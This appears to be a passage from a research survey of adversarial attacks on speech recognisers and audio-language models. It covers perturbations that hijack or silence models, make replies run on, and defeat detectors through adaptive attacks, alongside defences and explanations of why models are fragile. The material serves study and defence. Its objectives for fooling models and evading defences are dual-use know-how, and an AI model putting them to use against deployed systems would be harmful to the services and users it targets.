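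The averages for the three sentences were 72.8%, 92.6% and 91.5%. Random noise with the same limit never produced any of them. But the test measured only text, with no door or other tool connected, so the result resembles a universal targeted attack on a speech recogniser more than a hijacked agent. The paper calls the perturbation perceptually subtle based on a spectrogram and reports no listening test. The limit was 0.02 of the format's maximum, the same as for the sound that silences Whisper, but here the noise covers the whole recording.

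The paper's strongest claim is that the same sound would threaten every private system with a public encoder, but the experiments cover only one combination of encoder and language model. The closest test is on Voxtral Small, which shares its encoder with the model used to make the sounds. Between 14% and 65% of the attacks carried over to it. AudioHijack optimises the final reply, but an attack that imitates a spoken sentence might carry over better, because any language model trained with that encoder should recognise the sentence.

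### Sound that spoils answers about video

Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, tested whether altering only the soundtrack can make a model that takes in sound, video and text answer questions wrongly. Their white-box, untargeted attack used one perturbation for many videos. They tried six objectives on VideoLLaMA2, first separately and then together. The table shows how many previously correct multiple-choice answers each attack changed. The last column gives a version of SNR that ignores differences in overall volume.

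| What the perturbation aims to do | Correct answers lost | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less probable | 10.3% | −11.5 dB |
| Change the encoder's output | 89.1% | −1.8 dB |
| Draw attention to the sound | 56.2% | 0.3 dB |
| Draw attention away from the picture | 18.7% | −1.0 dB |
| Make the attention random | 17.2% | 0.1 dB |
| Change the language model's internal vectors | 15.1% | 0.6 dB |
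| All six together | 96.0% | −6.2 dB |

The encoder was again the weakest point. Drawing the model's attention to the sound also worked fairly well, which fits Chen and colleagues' account of AudioHijack. With all six objectives, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 3.9%. That is worse than guessing among a few options, so the sound did more than deprive the model of a useful soundtrack. The model was also nearly as confident in its wrong answers (85% on average) as it had been in its right ones (93%).

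At 0 dB, the perturbation is as powerful as the original soundtrack, and at −6.2 dB it is about four times as powerful. Hussain and colleagues describe several of the attacks as having low perceptual distortion because their spectrograms scored well on a similarity measure designed for images. But a viewer would very probably notice noise as strong as the soundtrack.

The 96% figure also applies to only one model and one kind of question. The same perturbation changed only 13.8% of the correct answers about musical performances. Perturbations made for two newer models, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni, changed 5.1% and 4.4% of those models' correct answers. Those two figures come from the first objective in the table, which was also the weakest on VideoLLaMA2, so they don't prove that the newer models are robust. But the objective aimed at the encoder also had less effect on them, reducing the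 similarity between the original and altered encodings to 0.74 in Qwen 2.5 Omni and 0.93 in Qwen 3 Omni, compared with 0.50 in VideoLLaMA2.

### Replies that go on too long

Raina and colleagues silenced Whisper by making the end marker its first token. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried the reverse on audio language models that reply in speech or text, making the end marker so unlikely that the reply runs on. Every extra token takes computing time, so an attacker could use such sounds to slow down a service or increase its costs.

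A small probability of stopping at each step adds up over a long reply. If the end marker had the same probability p at every step, the average reply would be 1/p tokens long, so p = 0.005 gives 200 tokens. For 87% of replies to reach 1,024 tokens, p would have to fall to about 0.00014. The main part of the objective therefore pushes down the end marker's score wherever it is positive, with more weight on later steps, where the model would normally stop. A second part compares the expected length with the maximum:

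expected length = sum over steps t of t × p(t) × probability that the reply has not ended before t

As printed, the sum leaves out replies that never end. A perfect attack would then have an expected reply length of zero, so the program presumably counts such replies at the maximum length. Two further parts raise the scores of the most probable tokens and keep the encoding of the altered speech close to that of the original. The attack changes only the speech, not the pauses.

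Cheng and colleagues stopped every reply at 1,024 tokens and counted an attack as successful if it got that far.

| Model | Replies that reached the maximum | Average length, original speech | Average length, altered speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio (1.5 billion parameters) | 87% | 198 tokens | 942 tokens |
| Fun-Audio-Chat (8 billion) | 84% | 214 tokens | 920 tokens |
| Qwen2-Audio (7 billion) | 83% | 187 tokens | 913 tokens |

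Random noise had no effect. Reading aloud text prompts designed to produce long replies worked less than half the time. Most of the effect came from the end-marker part of the objective, and removing it cut the success rate on Fun-Audio-Chat from 84% to 12%. An objective that used only the end marker's score, without the refinements, reached 74% to 80%.

The altered replies mostly contained the same words as before, followed by long silences. The added sound was also far quieter than in the other attacks described here. It changed no sample by more than 0.0001 of the maximum amplitude, or about three 16-bit units if the researchers used the usual scale. They ran no listening test, but changes that small would be hard to hear in ordinary speech.

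It is less clear how much harm the attack could do. The replies became four to five times as long, but the experiments can't show whether they would have gone on forever. A provider could cap the length of replies or stop after several seconds of silence. Peak memory per reply rose only moderately, from 8.9 to 10.8 gigabytes for LFM2.5-Audio. For Fun-Audio-Chat, it rose to 21.9 gigabytes from a starting value that the paper gives as 20.3 in its table and 17.3 in its text. An attacker who sends recordings to the service directly could simply ask for a long answer, so a hidden perturbation is useful mainly for making other people's recordings take more computation to process.

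Perturbations made for one model rarely worked on another, succeeding in 7% to 13% of cases. Adding random noise of similar strength weakened them, and so did MP3 compression, which many recordings go through before they reach a model. Cheng and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows about the compression could allow for it when computing the sound.

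## Defences and the attackers who know about them

MP3 compression weakened Cheng and colleagues' sounds, but they expected that an attacker could get round it. Defences for audio models have often followed this pattern since 2018. A defence stops the published attacks almost completely, and then somebody designs an adaptive attack, which is one made with that defence in mind.

No defence can stop an attacker who may change the sound without limit because, as *Dompteur* points out, the attacker can replace the recording with a spoken command. A defence can still force the attacker to use a louder perturbation, so the most useful figure for comparing defences is the size of that increase in decibels.

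### Transcribing half the clip

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed a detector that works with any speech recogniser and needs no retraining. It transcribes the whole clip, then the first half alone, and checks whether the half-clip transcript matches the beginning of the full one. In ordinary speech the two should agree, because cutting off the end of a sentence barely changes how its beginning sounds. An attacker, however, computes the perturbation for the whole clip. DeepSpeech processes a clip both forwards and backwards, so removing the second half also affects its transcript of the first.

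| Clip | Transcript of the whole clip | Transcript of the first half | Words that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "then good bye said the rats and they went home" | "then good bye said the raps" | 1 of 6 |
| Altered | "this is an adversarial example" | "thes on adequate" | 3 of 3 |

The word error rate between the two versions is 17% for the clean clip and 100% for the altered one, and the detector flags any clip whose rate is above a chosen threshold. Yang and colleagues evaluated it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen altered clip gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the detector's AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, compared with 0.712 and 0.645 for a small network trained directly to separate altered clips from clean ones.

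Yang and colleagues also tried to beat their own detector. Altering only the first half of the clip succeeded 2% of the time, and altering the two halves separately and joining them failed. Their best attempt optimised the whole clip and its first half together. This cut the AUC to 0.607 when the detector also used the first half, but when the detector used a section of random length, the AUC stayed between 0.785 and 0.889. They concluded that the detector resisted adaptive attacks. In October 2019, *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* still called it "highly effective" against the usual kinds of attack.

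A few months later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reported an attack that beat it every time. The researchers had noticed that Yang and colleagues put no limit on the noise and still failed to fool the detector, which suggested a fault in the attack, since enough noise should always work eventually. They used nearly the same objective:

minimise loss(x + δ, t) + loss(first part of x + δ, beginning of t)

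In the second term, the beginning must come from the target sentence t, because the recogniser's current transcript of the whole clip may still be wrong, and aiming at that would make the two terms conflict. To handle the random cut, the researchers optimised for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the clip together, and the result also worked for cuts in between.

For every clip, DeepSpeech returned the target sentence and the detector missed the attack. The median peak change to a clip was 46 units, compared with 41 for an undefended recogniser, so the detector raised the perturbation's peak by about 1 dB. The researchers could not establish why the earlier attempt had failed, because Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code.

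### Transcribing a distorted copy

*WaveGuard* compares the transcript of a clip with the transcript of a distorted copy, using the character error rate. It tests five distortions. The three simple ones lower the sampling rate and restore it, round the samples to 6 bits, and turn down the highest and lowest frequencies. The fourth converts the sound to a mel spectrogram and rebuilds a waveform from it, which requires estimating the missing phase. The fifth, linear predictive coding, models each 25 milliseconds of speech as a source sound passed through a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then regenerates the speech by passing random noise through that filter.

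All five worked well against Carlini and Wagner's attack. In one example, the mel conversion turned a false command back into almost exactly what the speaker had said, while a clean clip kept its transcript under every distortion shown. The adaptive attacker then added one term to the objective, so that the distorted copy g(x + δ) also had to produce the target:

minimise c · ‖δ‖² + loss(x + δ, t) + loss(g(x + δ), t)

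| Distortion | AUC, original attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Peak of the adaptive perturbation relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning down high and low frequencies | 1.00 | 0.45 | −44.1 dB |
| Rounding | 0.99 | 0.11 | −36.7 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 | −32.7 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 0.21 | −16.7 dB |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 1.00 | 0.48 | −15.1 dB |

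Without a defence, the same attack needed −45.3 dB. The frequency filter raised this figure by about 1 dB and the mel conversion by about 30 dB. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector scored the altered clips as less suspicious than the clean ones, because the attacker had made the two transcripts of each altered clip agree unusually well.

The scores near 1.00 are weak evidence of security. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations are only just strong enough to work, so almost any distortion destroys them. A test on such clips can't show how much louder a perturbation must be to survive. For three of the five distortions, an increase of 13 dB or less was enough.

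The mel result is better. At −29 dB the detector still scored 0.97, and the adaptive attack never got the target sentence through the conversion. But the test covered only targeted attacks on 100 clips, and the attack came from the defence's own developers. It is difficult to calculate gradients through repeated rounds of phase estimation, as an attacker must, so part of the 30 dB may be due to the optimiser not finding the best perturbation.

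A defence can look much stronger than it is when the attack used to test it is poorly optimised. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-examined a group of image classifiers that vote together, whose developers had reported 48.4% accuracy under ten-step attacks. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding one of a different type brought it to zero. According to the paper, it is also a warning sign if an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence.

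### Deleting what people cannot hear

*Dompteur*, the filter that deletes sound below the hearing threshold, was designed to make attacks audible, on the assumption that they would still succeed. The filter has an adjustable margin. At 0 dB it removes only what the hearing model classes as inaudible, and a larger margin also removes faint sounds that people can hear.

The older attack, which hides its perturbation below the hearing thresholds, produced no adversarial examples against the filtered system. Testing only that attack would have made the defence look completely effective. The developers then adapted the attack by calculating its gradient through the filter and dropping the requirement to hide the perturbation. They tested this version on 50 clips with a single target sentence.

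| System | Successful attacks | Mean segmental SNR of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, hidden perturbations | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| *Dompteur*, margin 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| *Dompteur*, margin 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| *Dompteur*, margin 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| *Dompteur*, margin 14 dB | 0 of 50 | |

The paper's headline figure of 24.33 dB of added noise is the difference between the first row and the row for 12 dB, so it depends on the two attacks that succeeded at 12 dB. Deleting only inaudible sound (a margin of 0 dB) raised the noise an attacker needed by about 5 dB. In music, it required no extra noise by this measure, and all 50 attacks succeeded with a slightly better SNR than unhidden attacks on ordinary Kaldi.

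The larger margins reduced accuracy. Kaldi's word error rate on clean speech was 5.90% without any filter, 6.10% with a margin of 0 dB and 7.83% with 14 dB. The adaptive attack may also have missed some solutions. It sets the gradient to zero for every component the filter deletes, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow towards raising a component slightly above the threshold, where the filter would keep it.

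When the developers gave filtered recordings to an ordinary Kaldi system, its error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. This suggests that the system had been using sound that people cannot hear, though some of the rise may come from unfamiliar input. They also trained a system on filtered sound, and it did almost equally well on filtered and unfiltered speech.

### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from data in many small steps, so that it can eventually turn pure noise into a realistic recording. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, used one to clean recordings before classification. Their defence, AudioPure, first adds noise z on purpose:

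noisy clip = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

where a is slightly below 1 and falls with every step. The added noise drowns the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes both. By default AudioPure uses three steps of the 200 for which the model was trained.

The best number of noise steps depends on how loud the attack is, which the defender doesn't know in advance. Under a ten-step attack that changed no sample by more than 0.002 of the maximum amplitude (about 66 units), one step of noise gave 94% accuracy and ten steps of noise gave 67%, because too much noise also erases the speech. Against changes eight times as large, one step of noise gave 0%, three gave 53% and five gave 69%.

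Wu and colleagues tested the defence on a classifier of the ten spoken digits. The attackers knew about the defence and calculated gradients through the whole cleaning process. The table shows each system's accuracy under FakeBob, the score-based attack on speaker recognition, and after 100 steps of projected gradient descent, with a limit on either the change to each sample or the total size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖.

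| Defence | Clean speech | Limit on each sample | Limit on total size | FakeBob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

The evaluation avoids some common mistakes. AudioPure's accuracy stopped falling after about 70 attack steps, and averaging the gradient over many draws of the random noise barely helped the attacker. However, the task has only ten possible answers, and Wu and colleagues did not test a recogniser that transcribes whole sentences, although they expect the method to apply there too. AudioPure also takes extra time because it runs a diffusion model on every recording.

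The defence's success depended on whether the diffusion model cleaned the waveform or the spectrogram. With a model that cleaned the spectrogram, accuracy was 99% on clean speech but fell to 49% under the attack with a limit on the total size of the perturbation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram gives the model too little information.

### Training on attacks

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as two problems, one inside the other:

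choose the parameters that minimise the average, over clips, of the largest loss(x + δ, y) that a permitted δ can cause

Adversarial training teaches a model on attacked inputs, so the quality of the attack limits the defence. Kereliuk and colleagues tried it with single-step attacks in 2015 and got almost no protection. Wu and colleagues trained their digit classifier with ten-step attacks on half the clips, which raised its accuracy under attack from 1% to 71%. The adversarially trained classifier did better than AudioPure against the FakeBob attack.

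An ordinary gradient attack on such a network is already adaptive, because the defence consists only of the new parameters and the attacker has them. The attack still needs enough steps. The trained classifier was 86% accurate under a ten-step attack like those used in training, but only 71% accurate after 100 steps. It also did worse against an attacker who had the same total energy but could distribute it unevenly among the samples, because the training had not included such perturbations.

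The digit test showed no loss of accuracy on clean speech, but the undefended network scores 100% on that task, so it is too easy to reveal much. Wu and colleagues list lower accuracy on unaltered inputs among the method's main problems, and accuracy on such inputs also fell in the 2015 experiments on Latin music.

The other main problem is computing time. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations for each clip attacked. Strong attacks on speech recognisers take hundreds or thousands of steps, so repeating them throughout training is impractical. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found few attempts to train recognisers this way, and the one they describe, from 2018, used single-step attacks. The evidence that adversarial training protects audio models therefore comes mostly from classifiers.

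### A guaranteed radius

A better attack may defeat a defence that passed even a careful adaptive test. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem for classifiers by giving a mathematical guarantee. The defender makes many copies of a clip, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. If the noise is much stronger than the attacker's perturbation, the noisy copies of the altered clip are statistically almost the same as those of the original. The label frequencies can then differ only slightly, so a label with a large enough lead remains the most frequent.

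For noise with standard deviation σ, the guarantee covers every perturbation with

‖δ‖ < (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where p₁ is the probability of the most frequent label and p₂ that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The quantity on the right is the certified radius. If σ is 0.5 and the label wins 90% of the time with all the rest going to one rival, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

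For a one-second clip with samples scaled to between −1 and 1, the guarantee covers a perturbation that changes each of the 16,000 samples by about 0.005, or 166 units on the 16-bit scale. If the speech typically lies around 3,000 units from zero, the guarantee covers every perturbation at an SNR above about 25 dB, whatever method the attacker used to find it. But the noise the defence adds has a standard deviation of 16,384 units, so it is about 30 times as powerful as the speech. Few classifiers can still recognise a word under so much noise.

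Wu and colleagues combined smoothing with AudioPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before classification. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies per clip, 45% of clips were classified correctly, 40% were correct with a certified radius of at least 0.25, and 21% with a radius of at least 1. For a classifier trained on noisy speech and used without the diffusion model, the figures were 49%, 39% and 14%.

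AudioPure remained 84% accurate against the earlier attack that limited the perturbation's total size to 0.253. The guarantee for almost the same size covers 40% of clips. The comparison is rough because the smoothed version adds far more noise, but it shows how much of the measured robustness is unproven. Some of that unproven robustness may be real, though a stronger attack may reduce it.

### Voting over transcripts

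The formula requires one label to appear often across noisy copies of the input, which rarely happens with a speech recogniser. Olivier and Raj report that 100 noisy copies of one recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with noise 15 dB below the speech. Finding the most probable transcript would take thousands of runs.

They therefore voted word by word, using ROVER, a program that the US standards agency NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the outputs of several recognisers. It lines up the transcripts by when each word occurs and picks the most common word at each position. Suppose the transcripts of three noisy copies are "the rats bent home", "the raps went home" and "a rats went home". All three are wrong and no two match, but voting on each word gives "the rats went home".

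Olivier and Raj tested this on clean LibriSpeech recordings with DeepSpeech 2, which has a word error rate of 9.7% when nobody adds noise.

| Method | Word error rate, σ = 0.01 | Word error rate, σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| Majority vote over 100 whole transcripts | 27% | 69% |
| Word-by-word vote over 16 transcripts | 20% | 50% |
| Trained on noisy speech, one copy | 11% | 16% |
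| Trained on noisy speech, word-by-word vote over 16 | 9% | 12% |

Training on noisy speech helped far more than voting, but combining the two brought the error rate close to that of the undefended system. For a transformer that was not retrained, a standard speech-enhancement method removed some of the added noise before the vote. The transformer's error rate rose from 5.7% to 15% at σ = 0.02.

To test their defences, Olivier and Raj averaged the attacker's gradient over 16 noisy runs and left the noise removal out of the calculation, as Carlini and Wagner had done with MP3 compression. Against the strongest defence, the attacker needed perturbations ten times as large (20 dB if the figure refers to amplitude) to produce even part of the target sentence. This is good evidence that the defence helps, but the guarantee for classifiers does not apply to a sentence assembled word by word.

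A guarantee at these noise levels would also be weak. With σ = 0.02, even a transcript that won 99% of the votes would have a radius of only 0.047. Spread over a six-second recording, that allows a change of about five units per sample, far less than most attacks use.

### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Few of the defences described above from these two years have been tested against an attacker with full knowledge of them. The adversarially trained classifier of Arabic letters did face a basic adaptive test when its developers ran projected gradient descent on the trained network. Nguyen and colleagues did not design their altered clips to evade their check on a detector's explanations, and Cheng and colleagues did not try to get round the compression.

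Chen and colleagues adapted AudioHijack to their attention-based detector only by lowering one setting, whereas the attack that beat Yang and colleagues' test in 2020 was optimised directly against that test.

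## Explanations of the fragility and the tests of them

The leading explanations of audio models' fragility come from research on images, and audio researchers have tested only parts of them.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with the simplest kind of model, a linear score, which multiplies every input number by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose such a model scores one second of sound, or 16,000 samples scaled to between −1 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker changes each sample by 0.001 (about 33 units on the 16-bit scale), upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the changes then push the score the same way:

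shift = 16,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.16

If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the pushes would cancel, and the typical shift would be

√16,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0013

For a one-second clip, the aligned change moves the score about 126 times as far as random noise of the same loudness. The noise would have to be 42 dB louder to have the same effect. The ratio is the square root of the number of samples, so it grows with clip length and reaches 283 for five seconds.

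A model can cope with loud random noise and still fail under a quiet adversarial perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an image network that misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training on images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations left the error rate at 86% to 90%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

In Olivier and Raj's tests of Whisper, the largest model made about as many errors under an adversarial perturbation at 40 dB as under white noise at 0 dB, a gap of 40 dB. A linear score over a typical six-second clip would give a gap of about 50 dB. The comparison is rough because a word error rate is not a score and loud noise also destroys information, but Whisper is evidently not far from the linear case. Against copyright matchers, the advantage over random noise was only 10 to 12 dB. These matchers rely on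 the positions of spectrogram peaks, which do not respond linearly to small changes, and the attackers had only a surrogate model.

Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Their evidence is the success of their one-step attack, which is exact for a linear model and should fail on a strongly curved one. The attack raised the error rate on handwritten digits to 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a deep network. They add that a deep network, unlike a linear one, could in principle learn to resist such changes, but ordinary training does not require it to.

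*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation's assumption on image networks. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. The paper found many regions between them, and the direction of the one-step attack crossed significantly more regions than random directions did. It concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion is too strong, because neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope, and small changes would then still add up.

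A linear approximation of a model sometimes fails on audio. Carlini and Wagner gave this as the reason one gradient step could not make DeepSpeech transcribe a chosen phrase. The linear argument is that small changes to many samples add up. This explains why long recordings leave so much room for quiet changes, but not why the weights favour patterns that people ignore.

### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

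According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the networks have learned something real. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from the input, and write the correct label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if it stays so when an attacker does the worst permitted thing to every input:

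average of [smallest value of y · f(x + δ) over all permitted δ] > 0

Suppose y · f(x), the product of the label (±1) and a feature's value, averages 0.3 for one feature and 1.0 for another, and a permitted perturbation can lower either average by 0.5. The attacker can push the weaker feature's average to −0.2, so that it points to the wrong label, but can only reduce the stronger one's to 0.5. Ordinary training still favors using both features, because its loss depends only on predictions for unaltered inputs.

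To show that such non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. They took an image, say of a dog, and picked a new label at random, say "cat".
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as a cat. To a person it was still a dog.
3. They stored the altered image with the label "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set.
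4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered ones.

The new network classified ordinary images with good accuracy, although it had seen no correctly labelled cat. It could only have learned what cats look like from the perturbations, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training images. They used an adversarially trained network to rebuild each image so that it kept only what that network responded to. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images resisted attacks fairly well without adversarial training. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks.

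The experiments show that non-robust features can cause adversarial examples, but not that they cause all of them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything useful.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on sound, although the relabelling would be simple with a keyword spotter, so the audio evidence is indirect. Artist filtering showed that genre classifiers use patterns without musical meaning, but those patterns didn't work on new artists, whereas the patterns in the image experiment did work on new images. *Dompteur* is closer to a direct test. Deleting inaudible sound made an ordinary Kaldi system less accurate, but a system trained without that sound did almost as well as the original. The inaudible patterns were therefore useful but nearly redundant, which matters for the question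 of transfer below.

### What people and recognisers listen to

An attacker can also exploit the difference between human and machine hearing without access to the model. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* describes an attack that uses ordinary signal processing to remove parts of the speech signal that recognisers need but listeners do not miss. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, count signal-processing attacks among the few that transfer between speech recognisers. These attacks probably transfer because recognisers analyse sound in similar ways even when their networks have little in common. Some of the same researchers have proposed using such attacks to make audio captchas meant to be intelligible to people but not to machines.

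In *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks*, Tay, Ng, Chua and colleagues tried a cruder attack, laying a reversed copy of each recording over the original at five volumes. Five speech recognisers and seven people transcribed the results, along with examples made by Carlini and Wagner's method for DeepSpeech. The table gives the word error rates.

| What the clips contained | DeepSpeech | Average of five recognisers | People |
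|---|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | 13% | 34% | 7% |
| Reversed copy, equally loud | 103% | 101% | 77% |
| Reversed copy, 5 dB quieter | 82% | 84% | 36% |
| Reversed copy, 10 dB quieter | 63% | 69% | 28% |
| Reversed copy, 15 dB quieter | 35% | 51% | 10% |
| Reversed copy, 20 dB quieter | 23% | 44% | 8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 49% | 59% | 10% |

People did much better than the recognisers at every volume, which Tay and colleagues attribute to the brain's ability to fill in sounds that noise has covered. It is credible that people did better, but the details of the result are not. Each person transcribed clips of only one of the seven types in the table, so each figure in the last column apparently comes from one listener. One of the recognisers, Julius, got 76% of the words wrong on the unaltered speech. Tay and colleagues also claim that a reversed copy 15 dB quieter beats Carlini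 and Wagner's attack, but their own figures show the opposite for all five recognisers. DeepSpeech still got about half the words right under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which should not have happened if the attack had worked as designed.

The reversed copy is an audible second voice that was not optimised against any model, so the experiment measures how well a recogniser ignores a competing talker. More training data may help, as it did for Whisper in white noise.

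Differences between human and machine hearing explain why an attacker can hide a perturbation, but not why the perturbation fools the model. *Dompteur* is the best test of this because it removes sounds that people can't hear from the model's input. Adaptive attacks still succeeded, though with louder perturbations.

### Why attacks rarely transfer between speech recognisers

Both explanations developed for image classifiers are also meant to account for the transfer of adversarial examples between models. Ilyas and colleagues argue that two networks trained for the same task will learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that manipulates those features will fool both. This fits image classifiers, where Papernot and colleagues fooled the target model using only a crude surrogate, but it fits speech recognisers badly, because attacks transfer poorly between them.

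The clearest evidence comes from *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a systematisation of the published attacks on speech recognisers and speaker identification. They tested targeted attacks between copies of DeepSpeech 2 that they had trained in the same way. According to Olivier and colleagues, whose paper Abdullah co-wrote, the copies did not reproduce a single word of the target sentences. They describe the copies in one place as sharing even the random seed that sets a network's starting values, and in another as differing only in the seed. Either way, a tiny difference in training was enough to stop the attacks from transferring.

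In a 2022 follow-up study, Abdullah and other colleagues looked for the causes. According to Olivier and colleagues' summary, three properties of a recogniser hinder transfer: cepstral input, recurrent layers and a large number of possible outputs. DeepSpeech has the first two, and the third is inherent to speech recognition because the output can be almost any sentence.

The survey *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests instead that the perturbations in the DeepSpeech experiments had overfitted to one model. It cites *CommanderSong*, whose songs transferred from Kaldi to iFLYTEK's recogniser after the attackers optimised them with random noise. On this view, transfer depends more on the robustness of the perturbation than on the similarity of the two models.

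Olivier and colleagues tested the idea that precise demands are what make transfer hard. Five English words can form about 10²⁶ sequences, whereas an image classifier may have ten labels. They made an image attack more demanding by requiring a network to rank several wrong labels in a fixed order. With one label, the attack transferred to another network more than 30% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. As they added labels, the transfer rate fell to about the level of guessing, while the attack still worked on its own network more than 95% of the time. (More than 30% is well above chance, but it also shows that targeted attacks pass only partly between image models.)

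They also tested a speech attack with an easier target. On each of five small recognisers, they computed perturbations that only had to add the word "But" before the correct transcript. These worked on the other four recognisers 18% of the time on average, compared with 0% for perturbations that targeted whole sentences. The pattern held in both directions, so the precision of the target is probably a large part of the explanation.

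### The exception among self-supervised models

Some targeted attacks do transfer between recognisers that share a popular design, in which part of the training is self-supervised. In that stage, models such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Data2Vec typically learn to predict hidden parts of a recording. Olivier and colleagues computed perturbations on two such models at once and used a third to decide when to stop. During the attack they kept dropout on, which randomly disables parts of the network so that the perturbation can't depend on any one of them.

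The test used 85 adversarial examples made from LibriSpeech recordings, with an average SNR of 30 dB, which were given as files to 12 other recognisers. Targeted success is the share of the target's words that the recogniser transcribed, so 50% means half the words, not half the sentences.

| Recognisers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same kind of audiobook recordings as the surrogates | 50% to 81% | 100% |
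| Two pretrained partly or wholly on other speech | 20% and 22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 7.5% | 63% to 91% |

Researchers tested the effect of pretraining by comparing versions of wav2vec 2.0 that had the same design but different training. Perturbations made on versions with pretraining and full fine-tuning had a character-level success rate of 25% to 47% on separately pretrained versions and 7% to 11% on versions trained from scratch. Two unrelated sentences already score 15% to 20% on this measure, so the attacks on the versions trained from scratch failed. Those versions were also less accurate, but a pretrained version with similar accuracy was still easy to fool, so pretraining does make a recogniser more vulnerable to these attacks.

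Olivier and colleagues conclude that the surrogate needs pretraining too, but their evidence for this is weaker. Perturbations made on the versions trained from scratch failed on the pretrained ones. However, perturbations made on a pretrained version fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech also mostly failed on separately pretrained models. That version had a word error rate of about 11%, similar to the versions trained from scratch, so the surrogates' low accuracy may be enough to explain the failure.

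Olivier and colleagues' proposed explanation relies on the redundancy that *Dompteur* found. Speech contains far more cues than a recogniser needs to transcribe it, so two recognisers trained only on transcripts can learn to use different cues, and a perturbation aimed at one set leaves the other intact. A network trained to predict hidden parts of its input must learn nearly everything in the sound, so two such networks have less room to differ. They did not measure this overlap, which they say would be difficult. Their explanation is still the best available, because it accounts for both the failure of attacks to transfer between ordinary recognisers and their success between networks trained to predict hidden input.

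The overfitting explanation also has some support. When Olivier and colleagues switched off dropout, the attack on the surrogate converged faster but no longer transferred. However, dropout alone did not make attacks transfer to recognisers without pretraining, so transferring whole-sentence attacks seems to require both a robust perturbation and similar models.

### Shared encoders

Adversarial examples transfer poorly between speech recognisers, which has protected these systems by accident. *Devil's Whisper* therefore had to train a surrogate on each commercial service's outputs. This protection depends on developers training their models separately, and many no longer do.

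Olivier and colleagues' comparison includes a direct test of the effect of shared pretraining. Three of their recognisers began as the same pretrained network and differed only in whether they were fine-tuned on one, ten or 960 hours of transcribed speech. Targeted attacks computed on one of the three scored 43% to 81% on the others. Attacks computed on the ten-hour version transferred poorly to separately pretrained networks but well to the other two.

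Nafez and colleagues found the same pattern with untargeted attacks on models fine-tuned from four public models, two of them versions of Whisper. Fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the weakness. Untargeted damage can be hard to notice because the output may still be fluent. Under attack, one Whisper model transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit.

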